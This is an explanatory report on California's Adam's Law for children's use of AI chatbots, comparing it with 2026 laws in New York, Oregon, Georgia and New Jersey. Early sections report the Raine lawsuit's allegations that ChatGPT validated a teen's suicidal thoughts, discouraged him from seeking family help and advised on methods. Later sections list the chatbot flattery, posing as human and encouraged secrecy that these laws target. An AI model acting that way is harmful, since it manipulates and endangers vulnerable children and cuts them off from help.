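# Could California's Adam's Law become the national template for regulating children's use of AI chatbots?

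## What is Adam's Law, and who says it could become a national standard?

Adam's Law is a California statute that sets safety rules for children's use of AI chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as Senate Bill 1119 on September 10, 2026. Companies that offer these chatbots in California will have to either find out which users are under 18 or treat everyone as a child. If they allow children to use a chatbot, they must assess its risks before releasing it and limit how long a child can chat, and the largest companies must also hire outside auditors. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its requirements start on July 1. Congress had passed no comparable law when Newsom signed the bill, but New York, New Jersey, Georgia and Oregon also enacted chatbot laws in 2026. Four days after the signing, *Fortune* magazine suggested that California's law could become the national standard.

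### Which chatbots count

Adam's Law applies to "companion chatbots", a term whose definition it takes unchanged from an earlier California law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by showing human traits and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. This definition covers more than apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a friend, a partner or a mentor.

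The word "capable" makes the maker's purpose irrelevant, so a general assistant can qualify if it will act as a friend when a user wants one. Lawyers at the firm ZwillGen concluded that SB 243 captures most general-purpose language models on the market. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), written for the same firm after the signing, made the slightly more cautious prediction that the law would reach "some" general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a draft from June, lists ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possible companion chatbots because many such systems talk in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter users.

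A 2025 analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 243* contrasted "general-use models" such as ChatGPT and Gemini with platforms marketed as companions. An operator (the law's word for whoever makes the chatbot available in the state) could cite that passage to argue that the law doesn't cover its general-use chatbot. That argument would be hard to win. The law's definition contains no marketing test, and TechNet, a trade association that wanted the bill changed, complained that it covers general-purpose systems. OpenAI also discusses the law as one that governs ChatGPT.

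SB 243 excludes three kinds of product:

- bots that serve only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to draw an emotional response.

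The first exclusion is narrow because of the word "only". An assistant that helps with a spreadsheet but will also talk a teenager through a break-up does not qualify. Adam's Law adds exclusions for colleges that provide a chatbot exclusively for educational settings and for employers that provide one exclusively to their staff, but not for elementary or high schools. An operator that keeps children out altogether is exempt from most of the law, but it must still establish users' ages and publish how it does so.

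### From the Raine case to the signing

The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from seeking his family's help, advised him on methods and encouraged him to drink alcohol. The bill's sponsors present these allegations as fact. The California Senate's press release on the bill's passage, *A Victory for Children*, attributes Adam's death to "coaching by ChatGPT". His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward".

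After the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert when the system detected acute distress. Adam's Law requires several of these tools. This matters for the law's prospects elsewhere because the best-known company it regulates had started building similar tools before the legislature required them.

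California enacted its first law on the subject, SB 243, in October 2025. It requires operators to keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for all users, and adds a few rules for users the operator knows are children. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions. He warned in his veto message that the bill might end up banning the products for children entirely, and promised to work on another bill the following year.

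OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a similar 2025 bill co-sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. On January 9, 2026, the two organisations merged their rival ballot initiatives into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the measure included age assurance, parental controls, a ban on advertising aimed at children and rules against emotional manipulation. Child-safety and civil-society groups objected to the measure and to its backers' decision to bypass the legislature, and the backers halted it. Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks took up its framework in SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill.

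The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 64 votes to 4, and the Senate gave it final approval on August 31 by 39 to 0. Newsom signed it along with a dozen other bills on children's online safety. Lecher (2026) noted in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that SB 1119 had broader support than the social media law in the same package.

### What operators must do, and when

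The table follows the chaptered text, the version the Secretary of State filed as law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, reproduces that text in full.

| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Establish each user's age, or give every user the protections meant for children | Every operator | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish a description of the age assurance in use | Operators that exclude children | July 1, 2027 |
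| Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, assess the risk of covered harms (physical, financial, severe psychological, privacy, discrimination) and reduce it | Operators that admit children | July 1, 2027 |
| Publish a child safety policy and open a channel for reporting incidents | Operators that admit children | July 1, 2027 |
| Refer children in crisis to help; if a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, notify a parent through a linked account or give the child a direct path to a crisis line | Operators that admit children | July 1, 2027 |
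| Set defaults that only a parent can change: no push notifications, one hour per session, two hours per day, no memory of past conversations (with exceptions at 16 and 17) | Operators that admit children | July 1, 2027 |
| Take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, among them encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and flattering to excess | Operators that admit children | July 1, 2027 |
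| Refrain from selling children's personal information and from targeting advertisements with what a child reveals in chat | Operators that admit children | July 1, 2027 |
| Commission a child safety audit every two years | Operators that admit children; until 2032, only those with at least $500 million in yearly revenue | First audit by January 1, 2029, or before a later launch |

Public prosecutors can seek penalties for any violation. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over some of them.

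Anyone who looks up the law will find older versions. The draft that the Assembly committee analysed in July included yearly audits and risk assessments. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes a yearly assessment and a yearly public report by the Attorney General, but the statute further down the page contains neither.

The staggered dates also leave a six-month gap in which neither the old rules for child users nor their replacements will be in force. Since January 1, 2026, SB 243 has required an operator that knows a user is a child to tell the child that the chatbot is AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. The first section of SB 1119 deletes all three rules. Nothing in the act postpones that deletion, so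 it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the sections that replace the old rules don't begin until July 1.

Some protections remain during those months. The suicide and self-harm protocol stays in force because it protects users of any age. Operators must also still disclose that a chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some children. The new age rule starts in January, so a company has to learn which users are children half a year before most of its duties toward them begin. It can choose to treat everyone as a child instead, but the protections it must then extend to everyone will not have started yet.

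The gap may well be an accident. TechNet had complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of notices to children, and committee staff suggested aligning the bill with existing law. Deleting the old rules removes the overlap, but the deletion should have taken effect in July, at the same time as the replacements. The effect on ChatGPT is probably small, because OpenAI already gives users under 18 break reminders and limits on sexual content. But a less careful operator will have fewer obligations toward children in spring 2027 than in autumn 2026.

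### Where the "national standard" claim comes from

The headline of the *Fortune* article, published on September 14, described "tense negotiations" with OpenAI over the law and ended, "It could become a national standard." *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) is mainly about OpenAI, but it makes three points that bear on the prediction.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, worked with the bill's three authors. An unnamed source described "moments of intense negotiation" but did not say which points caused them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic, which does not admit users under 18, won relief from most of the duties. This suggests that the industry can accept the result, but it is weak evidence that anyone outside California will adopt it.

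Forlini also quotes O'Leary, who wrote on LinkedIn after the bill passed, "We believe that it will set the standard for AI youth safety moving forward." OpenAI has a stake in whether that happens, and this endorsement is bolder than what the company published under its own name. In a letter to Newsom dated August 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote that California had "an opportunity to set a strong standard". Three days later, O'Leary (2026) repeated the phrase in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* and added that Congress had not acted, but neither document calls the bill a national standard.

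Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, relaying a Politico report, says that lawmakers amended the bill on the same Friday as the letter, in part to narrow when families could sue, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to reach the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and it is unclear whether Altman influenced the amendments. The text that OpenAI praises is milder than the version the committee analysed in July.

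The third element in Forlini's article, OpenAI's change of strategy, is the most substantial. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned of "a patchwork of state rules" and urged California to harmonise its regulation with national and global standards. Chris Lehane, its chief lobbyist, wrote approvingly that year of proposals in Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that by 2026, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI was trying to shape laws in a "critical mass" of states. Lehane calls this plan "reverse federalism". Curi (2026) explains in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that under the plan, large and powerful states adopt similar rules until these amount to a national standard in practice.

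This mechanism has a company with the money to push it, but its track record is in another field. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) gives as its examples of converging states California, New York and Illinois, whose laws place safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. A children's chatbot law regulates the design of a consumer product, including minutes of use per day, and gives families grounds to sue, so agreement on frontier-model laws does not predict agreement on this one.

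In September, OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national rules while continuing to back state bills on frontier safety and on young people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Its president, Greg Brockman, has personally given tens of millions of dollars to a super PAC (a political fund that can spend without limit) that opposes state AI laws. Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that these positions are consistent because OpenAI wants to help write the rules, whichever government issues them. If Stan is right, OpenAI would support the California text only until the federal government offered something it liked better.

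The bill's authors made the prediction before *Fortune* did, in their press release when the legislature passed the bill. Bauer-Kahan said that it "sets a new national standard", Padilla said that it "stands to become the national blueprint", and Wicks expected it to be "a model for the country". On September 1, Gizmodo wrote in a subheading that the bill could set "a nationwide standard". The press release identifies no state that planned to copy the bill and no company that planned to apply it elsewhere. Padilla came closest to giving a reason, saying that California was filling a void left by Washington. That explains why a state would legislate, but not why other states would choose California's text, and in July two advocacy groups were asking California to borrow from a bill that had recently passed in New York.

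### Three routes to a national standard

A state law can spread across the country in at least three ways, and the people quoted above rarely say which one they mean.

Companies might apply California's rules to all their American users, even if no other government acted, because running one version of a product is simpler than running several. A child in Ohio would then get the one-hour session limit, but Ohio's attorney general could not enforce it under California's statute, and the company could drop it in Ohio at any time.

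Other legislatures might copy the law, which is the route Lehane describes and Padilla's "blueprint" implies. Each state would then have rules that its own officials can enforce. Each state could also change the provisions, and one that adopted the time limits without the audits would have a much cheaper and weaker law than Adam's Law.

Congress might write the California model into federal law. Only this route would bind every operator in the country at once, but it is also the riskiest for California, because a federal statute can override state law (preemption) and replace it with a weaker rule.

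Progress on one route can make another more or less likely. If several big states passed close copies, companies would have less commercial reason to offer separate versions in the remaining states. If those states passed conflicting laws instead, companies would have a stronger case for asking Congress to override all of them, including California's.

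## What did New York, New Jersey, Georgia and Oregon enact in 2026?

New York, Georgia and Oregon enacted laws on children's use of chatbots in 2026. New Jersey instead enacted a design code for social media and similar services, and its chatbot bills were still in committee in mid-November.

Like Adam's Law, the three chatbot laws require operators to keep a chatbot from producing sexual content for a child, simulating romance, encouraging self-harm or presenting itself as human. The laws differ in which chatbots they cover and how much effort operators must make to comply. New York's is the strictest on both counts, while Oregon's and Georgia's leave out more products than California's does. A legislature looking for a model in 2027 can therefore choose a stricter or looser text than California's.

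### New York: twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law (S9051-B in the Senate, A10379-C in the Assembly) on October 28, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, which gives operators about nine weeks to prepare. California's conduct rules start six months later, so a company that wants a single US version of its chatbot for children has to comply with New York's law first.

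The law regulates "covered AI companions", which the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines to include any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The name is misleading because the system need not form a relationship or meet a social need. ChatGPT and Gemini easily meet the definition, and so does a homework helper that answers follow-up questions. The legislature kept the wording of the definition from the bill's January draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), but changed the term from "advanced chatbot".

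New York allows few exemptions. A bot for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance is exempt only if it cannot respond on any other topic. Systems that a business uses internally are also exempt. Unlike California, New York does not exempt video game characters or smart speakers.

An operator may not give a user in New York any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features" unless it has established, by a permitted method, that the user is not a child. The table lists these features alongside the fourteen kinds of conduct in section 21812(d)(5) of Adam's Law, using each statute's own letters and numerals.

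| Subject | New York bans | California requires reasonable measures against |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as human | Suggesting that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions (a); deceiving children about its mechanical, non-sentient nature (g) | Claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human (vii) |
| Relationships | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure (b) | Expressing or simulating romantic interest (x); claiming to understand the child through a special relationship (xi) |
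| Opinions | Output framed as a personal opinion or an emotional appeal (c) | No equivalent |
| Flattery | Flattery or sycophancy (d) | Excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context (xiii) |
| Feelings | Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response (e) | Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support (xii) |
| Memory | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago (f) | Nothing in this list; a separate default limits memory |
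| Self-harm and drugs | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol (i) | Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, narcotics, alcohol or disordered eating, or physical or severe emotional harm to others (i) |
| Secrecy and help | Encouraging a user to keep the chats secret, withdraw from people or avoid professional or adult help (j) | Discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult (v); encouraging a child to evade parental controls or hide use (xiv) |
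| Time spent | Output that puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails (k) | Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often (vi) |
| Sex | Output that is, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material (l) | Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with a child (iii); depicting the child or anyone else in it, including in deepfakes (iv) |
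| Health care | No direct equivalent | Attempting to diagnose or treat the child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device (ii) |
| Money | No equivalent | Soliciting gifts or purchases as the price of the relationship (viii); carrying advertisements that break the law's advertising rules (ix) |
| Later additions | Any other feature simulating companionship or deceiving children that the attorney general identifies by regulation (h) | None without a new statute |

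Where the lists overlap, New York's wording usually reaches further. California allows a chatbot to act as a child's tutor or coach if it avoids romance and claims of a special bond. New York's wording bars a chatbot from introducing itself as a child's maths tutor, since that implies a professional relationship. If a child asks a chatbot which of two poems it prefers, it can compare their rhymes but cannot state a preference, because the ban on opinions covers "prompted" ones. An AI-driven knight in a video game would break the law by speaking in character, because that would suggest he is a human fictional character.

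New York's final law bans flattering replies whether or not they are built to keep children engaged, although *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (Gioino, 2026) describes the ban as covering replies built for that purpose. The January draft banned flattery only when it took priority over the user's safety, but the final law omits that limit too.

New York's memory rule has the most worrying side effect. It bans features that use information about a user's mental health from any earlier session, with no exception for safety. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she is thinking about suicide, and on Thursday asks it how many of her mother's pills would be dangerous. Thursday's question is alarming because of Monday's conversation, but the rule bars the chatbot from using that conversation. California's definition of conversational memory excludes information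 "necessary to ensure the child's safety", so a chatbot there can connect the two conversations even with memory switched off. New York's law was inspired partly by the case of Adam Raine, whose family alleges that ChatGPT harmed him over several months, so it is strange that the law discourages chatbots from making such connections. The attorney general could perhaps fix the problem by regulation or never sue over it, but a cautious operator will follow the statute as written.

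California's list is broader than New York's in a few areas, mainly health care, money and harm to other people. New York's January draft covered encouragement of "substantial physical harm to others", but the final version does not. A chatbot built to New York's rules would therefore need some changes to satisfy California's.

### A ban or a reasonable effort

Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures to prevent" the fourteen kinds of conduct. A company might test its chatbot on thousands of simulated conversations with teenagers, train it not to gush, and check samples after release, and the chatbot might still tell a lonely 15-year-old that he is the most remarkable person it has ever met. In California the company would have a defence, because a measure can be reasonable and still fail once. The statute doesn't define "reasonable", so a court would have to decide how much testing was enough,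 probably with the company's own risk assessment as evidence.

New York makes it unlawful to provide an unsafe feature, defined as one that generates the listed output "at any point" in an interaction. A developer's efforts to prevent that output are no defence. Read literally, a single such message breaks the law. This is a severe rule for language models, because their answers vary between conversations in ways developers cannot fully predict.

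An operator's best argument would be that New York's law bans only "design features", meaning what a company has built into the product, and that one stray message is a malfunction. The phrase "at any point" weakens this argument. If it succeeded, New York's rule would be much closer to California's.

A ban is easier to enforce, at least on paper, because an investigator needs a transcript rather than an inquiry into the company's engineering. It also gives operators a strong reason to strip the children's version of anything that might go wrong, including useful features such as role-play for practising a foreign language. A duty to take reasonable measures lets an operator keep a risky feature and improve it, but families and prosecutors must then show that the company's precautions fell short. Oregon and Georgia both chose "reasonable measures" for most of their conduct rules, so California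 is in the majority on this point and New York is alone.

### The business objection in New York

The Business Council of New York State criticized the bill's definition of a chatbot as overly broad. In a May 9 memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), it argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors from accessing increasingly essential online and technological tools".

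The memo came before the final text, which FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companies from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026) dates to June 1. The final text removed the January draft's ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me" and added an exemption for single-purpose research and technical tools, both changes that businesses might have wanted. But the definition's core wording did not change between January and June, so the Council's main complaint still applies.

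The Council is right that the definition is broad, but "ban" is an overstatement. A plain chatbot that explains photosynthesis and corrects French homework, without compliments or opinions, remains lawful for a child of any age. Whether children lose access depends on whether companies build that version. Large companies probably will, because the law also protects users whose age the company has not established, so without a plain version they would have to turn away every adult who declines an age check. A small company with few young users might well turn them away.

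The bill's supporters replied mostly by pointing to the harm. Assemblymember Alex Bores, its sponsor, acknowledged that technology and business groups opposed it but said lawmakers had to regulate chatbot developers to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. Common Sense Media called the bill "a model for other states to follow". The Assembly passed it unanimously, and when Hochul signed it, she said no company should be selling children chatbots that pretend "to be their friend or more".

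The Raine case provides a good answer to the complaint about the definition. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and OpenAI did not sell it as a companion, so a law limited to products designed for companionship might have missed the product that Adam's parents blame for his death.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, told Levy that several of the twelve categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a boy writes that he can't face school tomorrow and the chatbot asks whether someone is hurting him, that is surely a direct response rather than an unsolicited question about his emotions, but a nervous company might remove the question anyway. California's law specifies that its list does not stop a chatbot from giving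 children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying, while New York's has no such clause. Gluck nevertheless thought that other states might adopt either approach when their legislatures reconvene in 2027.

### Oregon: chatbots designed for a relationship

Oregon was the first of these states to act. Its governor signed Senate Bill 1546 on March 31, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions*.

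The definition in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is much narrower than New York's. It covers AI designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship, whether platonic, intimate or romantic. The system must also do all three of the following: use what it remembers from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

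Oregon's law clearly applies to Replika, but less clearly to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can remember users and will discuss a break-up at length, but OpenAI could argue that it did not design the product to simulate a relationship, or that ChatGPT seldom raises feelings unless the user does. California's wording rules out the design argument because it covers what a chatbot is "capable" of doing. If that argument succeeded in Oregon, the state's law would not cover ChatGPT, the chatbot in the Raine lawsuit.

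Oregon's exclusions are also broad. The law excludes software that operates solely for education, financial services, patient care or productivity, among other purposes, even if it is highly conversational. It also excludes stand-alone voice assistants, without California's condition that they not sustain a relationship with the user.

For the chatbots that remain, the conduct rules apply once an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a child. The operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from:

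- claiming to be sentient or human, or simulating emotional dependence on the user;
- simulating romantic interest, using sexual innuendo or role-playing romance between an adult and a child;
- producing sexually explicit images or suggesting that the child engage in sexually explicit conduct;
- using rewards or affirmations to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a child spends;
- feigning distress or loneliness when a child wants to leave or delete the account;
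- misrepresenting its identity, capabilities or training data.

The chatbot must also disclose that its output is artificial and remind the child to take a break at least every three hours. A suicide and self-harm protocol applies to users of all ages. It must refer them to the 988 crisis line, though it may refer those under 25 to a youth peer-support line instead. It must also provide for further intervention if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

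The first two items in the list have a drafting weakness. Oregon tells operators to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human, "including" statements that simulate romantic interest, but it does not ban simulated romance outright. A company could argue that a chatbot may flirt with a 14-year-old if "I am an AI" is printed above every message, because no reasonable person would take it for human. A court could reject that argument by treating the listed statements as deceptive in themselves, which is probably what the legislature meant. California avoids the problem by listing romantic interest as a separate item.

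Much of Oregon's law resembles SB 243, including the requirement to remind users every three hours to take a break, which California is about to drop. Oregon added useful rules against emotional manipulation but has no counterpart to California's risk assessment or default limits on use.

### Georgia: a narrow law with a long list

Georgia's SB 540 became law on May 11, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). California's conduct rules start the same day. All nine sponsors of the Georgia bill were Republicans, while Democrats led the California and New York bills, so both parties have shown they will regulate what a chatbot says to a child.

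The Georgia Senate first passed a version of SB 540 that regulated "conversational AI services". The House substituted a text about "AI companion chatbots", the Senate agreed to it, and Governor Brian Kemp signed it. The sponsor's announcement, *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (Georgia Senate, 2026), still describes protections for children using "conversational artificial intelligence platforms". The enacted text also keeps the term "conversational AI service", without defining it, in a provision that shields developers of such a service from liability when a separate operator offers it to the public.

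The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* closely follows Oregon's definition. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship through the same combination of memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue. Georgia then excludes systems "designed and marketed primarily" for software development, research, technical assistance or enterprise productivity. A company's advertising can therefore help exempt a product in Georgia, but not in California. Georgia also excludes educational tools tied to a specific curriculum, and characters from games, films or theme parks that stick to their subject. A video game knight covered by New York's law is exempt in Georgia as long as he does not discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual material.

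Georgia's conduct rules cover much more than Oregon's. When an operator knows or should have known that a user is a child, it must take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions, sexual objectification, simulated romance and encouragement of self-harm. It must also take reasonable measures against statements that encourage a child to keep secrets from a parent or teacher, withdraw from other people or rely exclusively on the chatbot for emotional support. The chatbot may not simulate guilt or abandonment when a child tries to leave, and it must disclose that it is AI every hour instead of every three hours.

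Georgia's law also lists techniques that keep children using a chatbot: prompting them to return for companionship, praising them excessively, discouraging breaks, offering unpredictable rewards, and soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Adam's Law uses the same phrase about purchases, but Georgia enacted it four months earlier, so some of what looks like a California model was already law elsewhere.

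Some of Georgia's provisions resemble those in Adam's Law but are weaker. Georgia targets excessive praise "designed to deepen emotional attachment or prolong use", so an investigator would have to show that the praise had one of those purposes. Under Adam's Law, an investigator would only have to show that the praise was out of proportion to the context. Georgia restricts encouragement of "exclusive" reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, while California restricts encouragement of any such reliance. Georgia also has no general rule against diagnosing or treating a child. It bars operators from knowingly having a chatbot claim a professional licence that they do not hold.

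In May, the National Law Review's *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026) described Georgia's companion law as the most demanding of any state's. By the end of October, California had added risk assessments and audits, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media was calling New York's law the strongest in the country. It is hard to turn a state's law into a national standard when it is the strongest for only a few months.

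### New Jersey: a design code that mostly misses chatbots

On August 11, 2026, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three bills on children's online safety, none of which is a chatbot law. The state's *New Laws Establish an Age-Appropriate Design Code and Social Media Research Center* lists them as the New Jersey Kids Code Act (A4015), a bill to set up a research centre on social media, and a bill requiring that centre to study warning labels.

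New Jersey has no separate companion chatbot statute either. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reported on November 17 that A5607, which would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users, was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. A5090, which would penalise generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, was also in committee. A more modest bill, A4732, would make operators tell users that an AI companion is not human. It moved to a second Assembly committee in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Requires artificial intelligence companion operators to provide notifications* (2026).

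The Kids Code takes effect on September 1, 2027, and its definition of an "online service" excludes most chatbots. According to Mayer Brown's *New Jersey Enacts Children's Online Safety Package, Including New Design Code Requirements* (2026), a service must display content its account holders generate, and interaction with other account holders' content must be a central feature. Instagram fits this definition, but a child's one-on-one chat with ChatGPT does not, because no other account holder takes part.

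Two kinds of chatbot come closer to being covered by the code. Character.AI lets users publish characters for other people to talk to, so New Jersey could argue that other users' content is central to the service. The company could reply that children interact with an AI model's output, not with anything another user wrote. A chatbot inside a social network is a clearer case because the code already applies to the network. The provider must set children's privacy to the highest level by default, send no notifications between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., avoid manipulative design and take all reasonable steps to keep certain design features from causing compulsive use. That last duty might extend to the chatbot if it is one of those features.

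Even then, the code would affect how the service presents the chatbot and uses a child's data. The duties Mayer Brown describes wouldn't stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, declaring its love or discouraging a child from talking to a parent. Supporters also presented the code as a social media law. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media praised it for holding "social media companies accountable". New Jersey therefore hasn't followed California on chatbots, although A5607 could still give it a quite different kind of chatbot law.

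### The five states compared

| State and law | Signed (2026) | In force | Products covered | Conduct rules for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | September 10 | January 1, 2027; conduct rules from July 1, 2027 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, including many general assistants | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct |
| New York, S9051-B/A10379-C | October 28 | January 1, 2027 | Almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation | Ban on 12 features, for children and for users whose age the operator has not established |
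| Oregon, SB 1546 | March 31 | January 1, 2027 | Chatbots designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Reasonable measures against posing as human, romance, sexual content, engagement rewards, guilt on leaving and misrepresentation; break reminder every three hours |
| Georgia, SB 540 | May 11 | July 1, 2027 | Much the same as Oregon, with an exclusion for tools designed and marketed mainly for software, research or office work | Reasonable measures against posing as human, romance, sexual content, self-harm, secrecy, isolation, excessive praise, guilt on leaving and pressure to return or spend; AI notice every hour |
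| New Jersey, A4015 (Kids Code Act) | August 11 | September 1, 2027 | Online services built around other account holders' content; not stand-alone chatbots | None specific to chatbots |

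## Who has to submit to a child safety audit, and what does it check?

Adam's Law requires companies to take "reasonable measures", and to check whether they have, it requires them to assess their chatbots' risks before each major release. Operators with at least $500 million in yearly revenue must also hire an outside auditor every two years. New York, Oregon and Georgia require neither step, so the audit is the most distinctive thing another state could copy from California. The legislature weakened the audit requirement considerably before passing the bill, and most of the first audits will probably take place before the state's detailed rules on auditors' independence take effect.

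### The operator's own risk assessment

From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows child users must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot in California. An update counts as a substantial modification if it "materially changes its functionality or performance", according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy's page. Replacing the model behind ChatGPT would surely count, but changing the colour of a menu would not.

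The assessment has to address every covered harm. The operator summarises its evaluation results, describes its methods and any child safety experts who helped it design new tests, and cites the public benchmarks and research it consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing nothing more. A company about to release a new model might simulate a thousand chats in which a 14-year-old hints at an eating disorder, and count how often the chatbot gives dieting tips. If the new model does so more often than the old one, the company has identified a risk and must take and document reasonable steps to reduce it.

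The wording leaves room for a careless company to do little testing. It calls for a summary of "any evaluation" of each harm, so an operator that never tested for financial harm could argue that it has nothing to summarise. The duty to reduce risks covers only those "identified in the risk assessment", which gives operators a reason not to look very hard. The more demanding June draft required operators to consider differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use, but the final text contains none of these requirements.

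The final text requires an assessment only for new and substantially modified chatbots. A previous draft required chatbots already on the market to have a first assessment by July 1, 2027, whether or not they had changed. The difference will hardly matter to large developers, because they replace their models so often. But a small companion app could run unchanged for three years without an assessment.

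The operator doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to anyone. Parents see only the child safety policy, a "high-level description" of the operator's protections. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots, and an operator can reuse one it made under another law if the scope and effect are similar. The only test that must involve children checks whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Operators must run it by January 1, 2028, and every two years after that.

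### What the auditor examines

The statute defines a child safety audit as a check of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs in order to comply, which makes it more like a financial audit than a crash test. For the rule against excessive flattery, for example, an auditor would ask whether the company has a policy on flattery, who is responsible for it, how staff tested the chatbot and what they did about bad results. The statute doesn't require the auditor to talk to the chatbot, although a good auditor presumably would.

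The auditor then writes a report on whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" for complying. The report must include:

- the policies and practices for meeting each of the law's requirements;
- the measures the operator took against covered harms, with documentation of how it tested them;
- the controls behind the crisis protocol, default settings, conduct rules and limits on advertising and data;
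- any material deviations from the law, with an explanation;
- a detailed assessment of the operator's internal controls, including which senior staff run them and how much power they have.

The item on deviations is the most valuable to an outsider, because it obliges the auditor to record failures as well as policies.

Auditors have a right to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which should include the risk assessments. The operator must keep that documentation for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. The statute doesn't mention access to the model itself. To protect trade secrets, security, privacy or public safety, an operator can also make auditors read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Those precautions are understandable for a company guarding an unreleased model, but they make it harder for an auditor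 to check a suspicious figure later.

### Who sees the results

The full report goes to the operator. Within 30 business days of receiving it, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary covering all five subjects listed above, including deviations. A responsible officer has to attest that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator must also post a high-level summary on its website.

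The Attorney General can demand the full report only "for cause", a phrase the statute doesn't define. The operator has another 30 business days to hand it over and may redact trade secrets and private information if it explains what it withheld. The report remains confidential, though the Attorney General can use it in enforcement.

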